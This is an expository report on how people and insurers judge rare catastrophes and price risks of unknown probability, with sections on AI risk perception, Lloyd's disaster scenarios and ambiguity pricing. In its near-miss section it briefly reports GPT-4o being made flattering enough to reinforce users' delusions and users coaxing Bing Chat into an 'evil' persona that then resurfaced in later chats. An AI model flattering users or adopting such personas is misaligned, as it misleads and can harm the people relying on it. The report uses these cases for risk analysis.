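In *Sacrificing Civil Liberties*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser found related anomalies in beliefs about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also found that people feared very severe attacks, but that their best estimates of the risk were closer to the low end than the high end of the range they thought possible. People can therefore keep a frightening worst case in mind without letting it dominate their estimates.

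### Small probabilities treated as zero

When nobody draws attention to a rare disaster, people often ignore it. Kunreuther and Pauly describe a threshold model in which buyers and insurers consider only events whose probability is above some level *p*\* and treat less likely events as impossible, however large the loss.

For example, a factory manager who ignores accidents with an annual probability below 1 in 1,000 would consider a 1-in-500 accident costing $10 million, which has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The same manager would ignore a 1-in-2,000 accident costing $1 billion, although its expected loss is $500,000 a year. The mistake is to apply the probability threshold before looking at the size of the loss.

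Ignoring a small risk can be reasonable if investigating it takes more time and money than it is likely to save. Kunreuther and Pauly have also set out a model of this. The model suits a company with billions of dollars at stake less well than a household that doesn't spend a weekend studying flood maps. Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues write in *Reasoning about extreme events*, a review for the insurance industry, that many chemical companies underestimated the chance of a major accident before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India and were not prepared for one.

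People may not look for a probability at all. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes an experiment on risky management decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. Another group received precise probabilities, but fewer than 20% used the word "probability" when explaining their thinking. The second result is weaker evidence, because participants may have considered the numbers without mentioning them.

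In a 1993 laboratory experiment, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. The bids fell into two clusters, with many people offering nothing and others offering well over the expected loss. An average would hide this split. If the expected loss is $50, and half of a group would pay nothing for cover while the other half would pay $200, the average offer is $100. An insurer that saw only the average might conclude that demand was strong everywhere, even though half the market would not buy at any price.

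People are more likely to give a small probability too much weight when someone states it explicitly. Vasiljevic and colleagues cite a study by Viscusi, Magat and Huber in which parents said what they would pay for a safer insecticide in a hypothetical purchase. They would pay $12.38 instead of $10 for a bottle that reduced the risk of injury from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, and $18.09 for one that eliminated it. The parents would thus pay $2.38 to remove the first 10 in 10,000 of risk and another $5.71 to remove the last 5 in 10,000, which is nearly five times as much for each 1-in-10,000 reduction.

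Slovic and colleagues found in *Preference for Insuring Against Probable Small Losses* that people also prefer to insure against losses that are likely but small. Insurance is best for roughly the opposite, unlikely but large losses, since most households can pay for a broken appliance but not a destroyed house. The research was part of a larger project that included interviews with 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them insured, and 1,000 homeowners elsewhere.

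### Learning from description and from experience

Whether people exaggerate or ignore a small probability depends partly on how they learned about it. In experiments by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues (2004), some participants read the probability of each outcome, while others learned about the outcomes by sampling them repeatedly. Those who read the probabilities tended to give rare outcomes too much weight in their choices, and those who sampled gave them too little.

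Chance alone would produce some of this gap. If many people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of a loss, about 82% of them (0.99²⁰) will never see the loss. The other 18% will see it at least once in 20 draws, which suggests a rate of 5% or more. A small sample therefore leaves most people thinking that the loss never happens and a few thinking that it is several times as common as it is, even if they reason well about what they saw.

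The same arithmetic applies to families that live for 20 years in a place with a 1% annual chance of flooding, and to companies using AI. If each company had a 1% chance every year of a ruinous AI failure, 97% of them would get through three years without one. Three years without such a failure is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small, and even weaker if the company has replaced the underlying model several times since it started using AI.

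Experience affects real purchases of flood insurance. Gallagher (2014) found that purchases rise after a flood and then gradually fall back. Vasiljevic and colleagues cite another study in which the number of flood policies sold rose and fell with the previous year's flood losses. Of the 841,000 new policies that Americans bought from the federal flood programme in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and only 20% after eight, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*.

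Some of these policyholders had moved. The average stay in a home was seven years, and if a seventh of the policyholders had moved each year, about 86% would have remained after one year, 73% after two and 29% after eight. Moving accounts for a good part of the eventual decline, but only about half of the loss in the first two years. The article's explanation is that people think of insurance as an investment and feel they have wasted their premiums if they make no claim.

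Earthquake insurance followed a similar course. In the California counties affected by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, 22% of homes had cover just before the earthquake and 37% had it four years later. By about 2015, with no severe earthquake in the state since 1994, only 10% of homes in its seismic areas were insured.

Buying cover after a disaster can be reasonable. Homeowners may learn from an earthquake that their house is weaker than they thought, or that the government will pay for less of the damage than they expected. Cancelling after a few quiet years is harder to justify. Even if the annual chance of a flood were 1%, five years without one would happen 95% of the time, so the homeowner learns very little from them.

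Purchases of flood and earthquake insurance are the best evidence that attention to rare disasters fades, because people were spending their own money. They are weaker evidence about why it fades, since a flood changes prices, government aid and mortgage rules as well as memories. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a description, but many, including the flight-insurance study, involve no real payment. Researchers have repeated the basic finding on imagination with elections, crimes, contests and diseases, but none of those studies involved a company being asked to insure against a disaster that had never happened.

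### Public reactions to AI risks

The experiments on AI mostly measure concern, and few cover insurance. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductory texts about either AI as a threat to human survival, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

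The headlines about human survival raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The study's main question was whether the headlines would make participants less worried about immediate harms, and they did not consistently do so.

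For the capability question, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which mixed judgements of what AI will do with judgements of what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. Participants thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones, but rated the impact of both about the same. Because a threat to human survival is larger than lost jobs or misinformation, the impact ratings are a poor guide to the size of the loss people had in mind.

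Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short stories, based on real incidents, about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for recipes. Participants named a wide variety of risks, whereas some earlier research had suggested that most people know only a few. This fits the idea that specific situations bring more dangers to mind. Participants were familiar with failures they could see in the output, such as hallucination, but often missed those that began earlier, such as a developer's misuse of data. Customers could likewise underestimate a defect in a shared model, which also begins with the developer. But Li and colleagues asked about everyday failures, so their results may not apply to catastrophes.

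*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked participants to rate their concern about twelve abstract types of AI risk, such as "ethical implications", and then the risk of ten concrete applications, such as public surveillance systems. Comparing the two sets of ratings can't isolate the effect of vividness, because "ethical implications" covers much more than surveillance, and some types, including misuse, had no matching application.

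The largest change in opinion came from a live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

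These people had chosen to attend, and their estimates were already much higher than those in earlier surveys of experts and the public. There was no control group, and the organisers repeated the survey straight afterwards, when some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. The audience heard arguments as well as descriptions, so the increase may reflect persuasion rather than vividness. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This is a reason not to conclude that experts are harder to frighten because they have seen through the stories. Learning the concepts may increase concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to learn them.

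Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, argue that extinction stories have not led to sustained public action. They say people avoid thinking about their own death and can't easily see themselves in an account of human extinction. They report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. Their argument doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, since a headline can slightly raise the perceived danger without leading anyone to act. It also resembles Sherman and colleagues' finding on diseases that are hard to imagine.

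None of these studies asked people to price insurance against the same AI disaster described in two ways. A direct test would give every participant the same probability and financial loss. Half would read that "a failure of a foundation model" had caused the loss, and the other half would read how a faulty update stopped payments at thousands of shops over a weekend. Participants would then make bids they might actually have to pay. Any difference between the groups' bids would show how much the description alone changed demand for AI cover.

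### When vividness corrects and when it exaggerates

Imagining consequences can make people's judgements more accurate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, who found that people judged the risks of Covid-19 better when they received facts and imagined the consequences. The facts were probably important, because picturing infecting a relative at dinner gives someone a reason to pay attention, while local infection rates can show whether the danger is high or low.

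Whether a vivid scenario improves someone's judgement of a risk depends mainly on what they believed before. Suppose a company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million to an AI failure, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If its manager has been ignoring the risk, and puts the chance at 1 in 500 after reading a detailed scenario, the estimated loss rises from nothing to $20,000, which is still wrong but much more useful. A manager who already put the chance at 1 in 200 would start with an estimate of $50,000. If the same scenario raised this chance to 1 in 50, the estimate would become $200,000, twenty times the true figure.

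Both managers could correct themselves if they had a reliable probability, but none exists for most AI catastrophes. Without one, a buyer's fear alone doesn't show whether they have stopped neglecting the risk or started exaggerating it. The choice of scenario also distorts judgement, because the events that are easiest to describe are not necessarily the most dangerous. A participant in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made this point about popular books on superintelligence. AI developers may instead underestimate risks they rarely picture, and Trout lists both availability bias and overconfidence among the weaknesses of a young industry.

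Vasiljevic and colleagues mention using several scenarios as a possible remedy, but say its value in underwriting has not yet been established. It would keep underwriters from judging the whole risk by a single story. But if support theory is right, a longer list of disasters will also make disaster in general seem more likely, unless the people writing the scenarios put as much effort into describing how a failure might be caught early or contained.

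## How disaster scenarios become loss estimates

An insurer with no record of a disaster can still describe how one might happen, estimate what its policies would pay, and compare that amount with its capital. Much of the work is counting, which the insurer can check against its own files. But some of the most important numbers, such as the share of customers who would suffer a loss, are usually guesses.

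### From a story to a sum of claims

The event needs a more precise definition than "a major AI failure", so that two people working separately would count the same losses. For example, the scenario could be that a developer releases a faulty update to a foundation model, the model then gives wrong answers to financial questions, and the developer corrects it after ten days.

The insurer next traces how the update leads to claims. A bank's AI agent might quote the wrong interest rate, customers might act on it, and the bank might have to compensate them. This step can change the loss estimate a great deal. Trout and colleagues note that most companies building applications on a foundation model keep a second provider ready. The backup would limit losses from an outage by taking over when the first model stops. It would help much less with wrong answers, because a failing AI agent often seems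 to be working normally.

Then comes the count. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 policies, 30% of the policyholders depend on the model, 5% of those make a claim, and the average payment is $2 million:

100,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × $2 million = $3 billion

If 10% of the dependent companies made a claim instead of 5%, the total for the same scenario would be $6 billion.

Only the number of policies comes from the insurer's records. Nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents rely on the same model providers, cloud companies or data sources, according to Trout and colleagues. An underwriter might reasonably put the dependent share at 20% to 40%, the claim share at 1% to 10% and the average payment at $1 million to $4 million. The estimated loss could then range from $200 million to $16 billion.

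Policy terms can change the result just as much. If each of the 1,500 affected companies loses $2 million but has a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $1.5 billion. If the policies exclude failures at an outside model provider, the insurer may pay nothing, leaving the companies to bear the whole $3 billion. The insurer also has to work out which reinsurance contracts would cover its losses, and how much it would recover. Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include all of this, along with probable maximum losses and the capital the disaster would use up.

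The last step is to decide whether to assign each scenario a probability. Suppose an insurer lists only three disasters: a $1 billion loss with an annual probability of 1 in 50, the $3 billion model failure at 1 in 200, and a $10 billion loss at 1 in 500. Ignoring years with two disasters, the insurer has a 0.7% chance of losing more than $1 billion and a 0.2% chance of losing more than $3 billion. A 1-in-250 chance is 0.4%, so the insurer's 1-in-250 loss is $3 billion. Lowering the probability of the model failure to 1 in 1,000 reduces the 1-in-250 loss to $1 billion.

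Catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes depend less on any single judgement of this kind, because they simulate thousands of events using long records of real ones. Loss estimates for AI disasters have to rely instead on a short list of scenarios written by people.

### The scenarios that Lloyd's requires

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where separate groups of investors, called syndicates, underwrite risks. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* explains that Lloyd's maintains a set of mandatory scenarios to stress-test each syndicate and the market as a whole. Every syndicate must estimate its losses from the compulsory events, which could affect most of the market.

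Lloyd's uses the estimates to limit how much risk a syndicate can take. Under its 2026 guidelines, a syndicate's loss from a scenario before reinsurance should not exceed 80% of the sum of its required capital and expected profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30%. A syndicate with £180 million of required capital and £20 million of expected profit could accept a scenario loss of up to £160 million, but only if reinsurance reduced its own share to £60 million.

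Each syndicate also reports on two scenarios of its own choosing, known as Alternative A and B. A syndicate worried about a shared AI model could use one to report on that risk. If the syndicate has an internal capital model, the 80% and 30% ceilings don't apply to these two scenarios, so it could report a very large AI loss without having to reduce its exposure under this rule. For 2027, Lloyd's has added a return in which syndicates describe their two scenarios in writing, which should make it easier to see whether many of them fear the same event.

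### A power cut and a payments attack

Lloyd's also publishes scenarios intended to help insurers consider a wider range of possibilities. In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group, imagined a cyberattack on the American power grid. In the scenario, malicious software damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without electricity.

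The researchers then considered whose insurance would pay. Power companies would claim for damaged generators, households for spoiled food, and businesses for lost sales, including some businesses outside the blackout area whose suppliers had stopped work. The researchers estimated claims of $21.4 billion and a loss to the US economy of $243 billion, rising to $71.1 billion and just over $1 trillion in their most extreme version. Claims were between 7% and 9% of the economic loss.

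The researchers called the attack improbable but technologically possible. They also judged that such events fell within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers should be able to survive.

In October 2023, Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts businesses around the world. The main estimate was a loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. The Cambridge Centre again took part. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the calculation covered 107 countries, used GDP as its main measure and estimated losses from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme.

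The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is near the bottom of that range. Reggiori Wilkes (2023) reported that the $5 trillion headline figure in a companion scenario on extreme weather was a weighted average of three versions, with losses from $3 trillion to $17.6 trillion. If the researchers calculated the cyber figure the same way, they gave the $16 trillion version a weight of at most about 9%, because a higher weight would have pushed the average above $3.5 trillion.

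The researchers put the probability of the cyberattack at roughly 3.3%, or 1 in 30 years, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, which adds that the attack is not considered likely. An event with a 1-in-30 chance each year still has a nearly 29% chance of happening at least once in a decade. It would also be far more frequent than the 1-in-200-year disasters that insurers' capital rules are designed to cover.

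In its notes on method, Lloyd's defines a systemic risk as one with low likelihood and high impact. It values the scenarios for encouraging creative thinking about plausible futures rather than for accurate prediction, and keeps them separate from the mandatory scenarios. This use is sensible, but readers may well mistake the 3.3% figure for a forecast.

Private insurance would pay for very little of such a loss. Carrier Management (2023) put worldwide cyber premiums at around $9.2 billion in 2022, about a quarter of 1% of $3.5 trillion.

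### Why cyber estimates differ so widely

Published estimates of cyber losses run from a few billion dollars to many trillions. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers decided to count, as the table shows.

| Event | What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage (2024) | Direct losses at Fortune 500 companies | $5.4 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage (2024) | All US losses | Tens of billions |
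| Attack on the US power grid (scenario) | Insurance claims | $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion |
| Attack on the US power grid (scenario) | Lost US output over five years | $243 billion to just over $1 trillion |
| Attack on a payments system (scenario) | Lost world output over five years | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion |

Both CrowdStrike estimates come from Trout and colleagues or a source they cite. Both estimates could be right, because the Fortune 500 figure excludes all the small businesses and public bodies that lost the use of their computers.

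Insured losses differ from economic losses partly because some companies have no cyber insurance and others have policies with low limits. The two figures also measure different things. If an attack destroys a generator, the owner may claim for the machine, but its destruction doesn't itself reduce GDP, which counts production. The lost electricity reduces GDP, and building a replacement adds to it. Insured losses can therefore include losses that the economic figure leaves out, so percentages like the 7% to 9% above are only a rough guide.

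A loss estimate also depends on the period it covers. Suppose a company loses $10 million of output in the year of an attack, then $3 million in each of the next four years because some customers never return. Its loss is $10 million over one year and $22 million over five. The five-year figure also requires a forecast of how the company would have grown without the attack. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $3.5 trillion over five years is less than 1% of output in that period, and a small error in the growth forecast could be as large as the loss.

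A model based on past incidents will usually give lower figures than a scenario written by a person, because no past attack has stopped payments across much of the world. Either figure could be wrong, since the model may miss a kind of attack that hasn't happened yet, and a writer can include any disaster, even one that would be almost impossible to carry out.

### Near misses that could have gone worse

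Counterfactual analysis stays closer to the evidence because analysts start from a real event and work out how the outcome could have been worse. Gordon Woo, Trevor Maynard and Julia Seria described the method for insurers in *Reimagining History*, a 2017 report by Lloyd's and the modelling firm RMS.

In December 1994, for example, hijackers seized an Air France plane in Algiers. French commandos stormed it in Marseille, and investigators suspected that the hijackers had meant to crash it in Paris. An insurer that asked what would have happened if the plane had taken off again would have arrived at a scenario much like the attacks of 11 September 2001, nearly seven years before they happened.

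An analyst can do the same with the CrowdStrike outage by changing one fact at a time. The faulty update crashed computers but left their data intact, and the company withdrew it within hours. The analyst could estimate the losses if the update had erased the data, or if an attacker had written it and blocked the repair. The analyst already knows how many computers receive such an update, so they only have to guess at the effects of the change.

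Trout and colleagues describe several AI incidents that would suit this treatment. In 2025, OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model was reinforcing some users' delusions. In a worse version, the model might have agreed with accountants' mistakes for six months before anyone noticed. In another case, security researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every AI agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. The analyst would only have to suppose that criminals found it first.

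In a third incident, in early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to act out an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. This unplanned feedback loop did little damage because the chatbot could only talk, but the same loop among agents that move money or place orders could be expensive.

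Insurers can also use near misses to estimate how often disasters will occur. Suppose developers release four faulty updates to widely used models each year, one in ten goes unnoticed for a month, and one in twenty of those affects financial or medical decisions on a large scale. The expected rate is 4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.02 disasters a year, or one every 50 years on average.

An insurer might get the first of those numbers from incident reports, but the other two would still be guesses. The rate may also change, because developers often improve their testing after a near miss. And the analyst chooses which facts to change, so the method will still miss disasters that don't resemble anything in the record.

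### Could $100 billion of damage cost trillions?

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. In the slowdown they imagine, insurers suddenly withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down and investors sell.

Trout and colleagues base the estimate on two Cambridge studies of cyberattacks, *Business Blackout* and the *Sybil Logic Bomb* scenario of 2014, rather than on a model of an AI disaster. In the Sybil scenario, someone tampers with a widely used database program, which then quietly corrupts data at the companies that rely on it. This is quite close to a defect in a foundation model, and the estimated losses were between $4.5 trillion and $15 trillion worldwide. *Business Blackout* gives the estimate much weaker support, since even its most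 extreme version cost the US economy little more than $1 trillion.

The historical figures in the same paper also suggest a smaller effect. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses on 11 September 2001 at $14 billion for lives and $42 billion for property, and the total loss at about $150 billion, roughly 2.7 times the direct loss. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total loss of about $270 billion. A total loss of $3 trillion would need a ratio of 30. For Covid-19, they put direct health-related losses at more than $10 trillion and the total at $20 trillion, a ratio of less than 2.

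An AI disaster could have a higher ratio. Trout and colleagues think the damage from the 2001 attacks could have been considerably worse without the federal government's intervention. The US economy also depends heavily on confidence in AI. By their account, the leading AI-related companies produced about three quarters of the return on the S&P 500 share index after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. A disaster that destroyed this confidence could cause share prices and investment to fall by far more than the value of the physical damage.

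With US output at about $30 trillion a year, a $3 trillion loss over five years would mean output averaging 2% below its expected level. That would be a severe slump, but not an absurd one. The loss would depend much more on the state of the financial markets than on the size of the $100 billion disaster. A $20 billion AI disaster could cost trillions if it burst an investment bubble, while a $100 billion disaster in calmer markets might cost a few hundred billion.

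The estimate is best read as a scenario in which a financial crisis follows an AI accident. It also supports the paper's argument for a much larger AI insurance market, which would benefit the lead author's employer.

### What scenarios reveal and what they hide

Scenarios help insurers find links they have overlooked. An insurer of household contents in New Jersey may never have thought of a cyberattack as a cause of claims until the grid scenario included food spoiled in freezers. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the market, according to Trout and colleagues, so two companies that use different AI model providers might still depend on the same cloud company. An insurer that sorted its customers by model would count these two as separate risks.

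Some possible causes involve no technical failure, so an insurer that looked only for outages and attacks would miss them. An appeal court could widen the liability of companies that use AI, which would raise the expected claims on thousands of existing policies in a day. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. A developer could also withdraw a popular model, forcing thousands of companies to switch to one they had tested less.

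Insurers may prepare for the scenario they are given and neglect similar ones. After working through a scenario about an outage at a model provider, an insurer might exclude outages from its policies and consider the problem solved. It could still owe billions if the model kept running but gave wrong answers.

Detail can make an estimate look more reliable than it is, just as it can make an event seem more likely. A report might give the day of the faulty update, the industries affected and a total of $3.04 billion. But if nobody knows whether 5% or 10% of customers would make a claim, careful work on everything else does little to improve that total. The range from $200 million to $16 billion would give an insurer a better idea of how much it still has to find out.

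### AI scenarios in 2026

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's RMS, research groups such as the Cambridge Centre, and British regulators to start building formal AI scenarios with loss estimates. The group included employees of Moody's Analytics and several insurers and brokers, so it was well placed to know how little such work existed, at least in public. They found plenty of research on the safety of individual AI systems, but none that focused on correlated failures across large numbers of AI agents. They guessed that no more than fifty people worldwide were working full-time on failures that arise when agents interact.

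Insurers have scenarios for some of the infrastructure that AI depends on. Cyber insurers have modelled outages at large cloud companies for years, and Lloyd's included a cloud outage scenario in its 2025 specification. Such a scenario would capture part of the loss if AI agents stopped working, but none of the loss if they kept running but performed badly.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Trout and colleagues endorse the call and add that each test scenario should include a loss estimate, because an insurer can't work out from a narrative alone how much capital or reinsurance it needs.

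The Lloyd's Market Association, or LMA (2026), reported in January that work was under way on other new scenarios: a limited war in the South China Sea, a credit "doom loop" and an optional scenario that underwriters would define themselves. The report came from a panel on political risk and credit, so it is weak evidence about whether other parts of Lloyd's were working on AI.

In May 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran an exercise called DyGIST. It sent insurers new developments in a scenario over three weeks. The LMA (2026) described the exercise as a live "fire drill" to test how well insurers prepared and responded, rather than a check on their models. This format would suit a scenario about a defect in a foundation model, because insurers would probably see a few odd claims at first, and would have to decide how much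 cover to keep selling before anyone had found the common cause.

Each year, the US Federal Insurance Office asks insurers that cover terrorism to model their losses from a particular attack. Trout and colleagues suggest that the office could choose an attack in which the attackers use AI.

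## How underwriters price a risk whose probability is unknown

An underwriter who knows the probability of a loss can calculate most of the price. For an AI catastrophe, the underwriter may have several estimates of that probability that differ by a factor of ten or more. The price then also depends on how the insurer combines the estimates, how much capital it holds in case the highest is right, and how hard it has to compete for the business.

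### The price of a known risk

If a $10 million policy covers a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would use up the whole limit, the insurer expects to pay an average of $100,000 a year. It might add $30,000 for staff, sales commissions and other expenses. If the insurer must also hold another $2 million of capital to support the policy, and investors want a 10% annual return on it, that adds $200,000 and brings the price to $330,000, less than a third of which covers expected claims.

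Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, leave out expenses and write the premium as

*p* = *L* + *y*(*Z*′ − *Z*)

where *L* is the expected loss, *y* is the annual cost of capital, and *Z* and *Z*′ are the capital the insurer needs before and after it sells the policy. The extra capital depends on what else the insurer covers, because losses that strike together require more of it.

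Economists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probability itself. Ambiguity affects both parts of the formula, because the insurer can't be sure what it will pay on average or how much capital would keep its chance of ruin below a threshold such as 1 in 200.

### Experiments on insurance professionals

In studies of ambiguity in insurance, participants, mostly insurance professionals, price hypothetical policies with and without a precise probability of loss. According to Dietz and Niehörster, they have consistently quoted higher prices when the probability was ambiguous. Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther, who published an early study in 1989, explained this by saying that when a loss is unlikely, insurers give more weight to the higher estimates of its probability. In a 1995 study by Kunreuther and colleagues, underwriters also reported that they would charge more when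 the probability of damage was ambiguous.

Hogarth and Kunreuther's mail survey of actuaries, published in 1992, suggests how professionals arrive at the higher price. Most of those who explained their reasoning started from the expected loss, and most of these then made a rough adjustment, such as adding 25%. This is quick, but a flat 25% is the same whether the probability is between 0.9% and 1.1% or between 0.1% and 10%.

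Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether the source of ambiguity affects what insurers charge. They asked 80 people at American insurers to imagine covering 1,000 homes, with a loss of $100,000 for each home severely damaged in a disaster. Two modelling firms estimated the annual probability of such damage. In one version, both firms said 1%. In another, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Each participant priced cover for flood, hurricane and house fire, with a different version for each. The table gives the geometric mean of the annual premiums per home, which reduces the influence of a few very high quotes.

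| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, participants charged 25% more when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms contradicted each other. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant. For house fires, participants charged about 8% less when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range, a difference that was only just significant. They charged more for disagreement on floods and hurricanes, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that insurers fear disagreement more than imprecision.

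The headline increases of 25% and 30% also need careful interpretation, because the benchmark of 1% is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. An insurer that gave the two figures equal weight would use their ordinary average, 1.25%, and expect to pay $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, which is already a 25% increase. The average premium exceeded these expected losses by 28% when both firms said 1%, 28% for the agreed range and 33% under conflict. Cabantous and colleagues ran a check based on the ordinary average, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250.

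The median premiums are better evidence of a dislike of ambiguity. When both firms estimated the probability at 1%, the median was $1,000, so the typical participant added nothing to the expected loss. The median was $1,500 when the firms agreed on a range, 20% above $1,250, and $1,925 when their estimates conflicted, 54% above it.

No money was at stake, and only three of the 80 participants were underwriters. Most were actuaries, and more than three quarters of the whole group had been in their jobs for five years or less.

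Participants also rated the modelling firms' competence. For house fires, all 26 who saw the firms agree on 1% thought them competent, compared with 15 of the 25 who saw them disagree. For hurricanes, disagreement made almost no difference to the ratings, and about half of the participants found it unusual that two firms had agreed on a precise 1%. Insurers seem to expect precise estimates only when there is plenty of data. A report that put the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly 1% should arouse the same suspicion.

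### Which kind of ambiguity AI presents

Expert estimates of AI risks can be imprecise or conflicting. Experts looking at the same few incidents might agree that the annual chance of a serious defect in a shared model is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. On loss of control, some experts are confident that the danger is great, while others are just as confident that it is negligible. An underwriter also has to allow for the possibility that the true probability lies outside every estimate because nobody has thought of the way the disaster will happen.

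Estimates of AI risk are probably much further apart than those in the experiment, where the higher figure was only four times the lower. Even with records of about 300 hurricanes, three leading modelling companies put the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year storm in Florida at anywhere from $54 billion to $151 billion, according to figures that Dietz and Niehörster cite. An extra 25% or 30% on the premium may therefore not be enough to satisfy insurers of AI.

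An insurer can reasonably charge more for ambiguity even if its average estimate stays the same. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies that all depend on one AI model. If each has a known, independent 1.25% chance of a claim, the insurer expects 12.5 claims, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Now suppose the chance is either 0.5% for all of them or 2% for all of them, and the insurer considers both equally likely. It still expects 12.5 claims, but the standard deviation is about 8.3. The claims are now correlated because the companies share the same unknown probability, so the insurer needs more capital.

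### A formula for caution

Dietz and Niehörster replace the rough adjustment with a rule that economists call α-maxmin, which Simon Dietz and Oliver Walker had adapted to insurance. The insurer collects several models of the risk and uses their average for the expected loss. For capital, it looks only at the most pessimistic and most optimistic probabilities of losing more than each amount *x*:

*Z* = min{*x* : α · P_max(loss > *x*) + (1 − α) · P_min(loss > *x*) ≤ θ}

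Here θ is the acceptable chance of ruin, such as 0.5%, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the insurer's caution. At α = 1, the insurer considers only the highest probability, and at α = 0 only the lowest. (The paper's text describes a weighted average of losses, but the formula averages probabilities, which can give a different result.)

For example, one model might give a 1% chance of losing more than $300 million and another a 0.1% chance. With α = 0.5, the weighted probability is 0.55%, so $300 million is not enough capital. With α = 0.4, the probability falls to 0.46%, and $300 million is enough.

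Dietz and Niehörster applied the rule to about 5 million homes in Florida, using 15 models of hurricane activity, a 1-in-200 threshold and a 10% cost of capital. Individually, the models gave total premiums from $8.8 billion to $16.3 billion a year. With α = 0.5, the premium was $11.3 billion, made up of $3.8 billion for expected loss and $7.5 billion for capital. With α = 1, it rose by 20% to $13.6 billion, about 3.5 times the expected loss.

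They also priced cover for 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The ambiguity came from six assumptions about how well the houses would withstand a storm. The premium at α = 0.5 was $934,322, about five times the expected loss, and full caution added another 43%. Both calculations treat the portfolio as the insurer's only business, which makes capital look more expensive than it would be for one with many other risks.

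Actuaries often simply average the models. An equally weighted average produced lower premiums than α = 0.5 in both places. In Florida, an insurer using that average would have had to add at least 15% to reach the same price. An extreme model counts for only one fifteenth of the average, but for half of the weighted probability under the α-maxmin rule.

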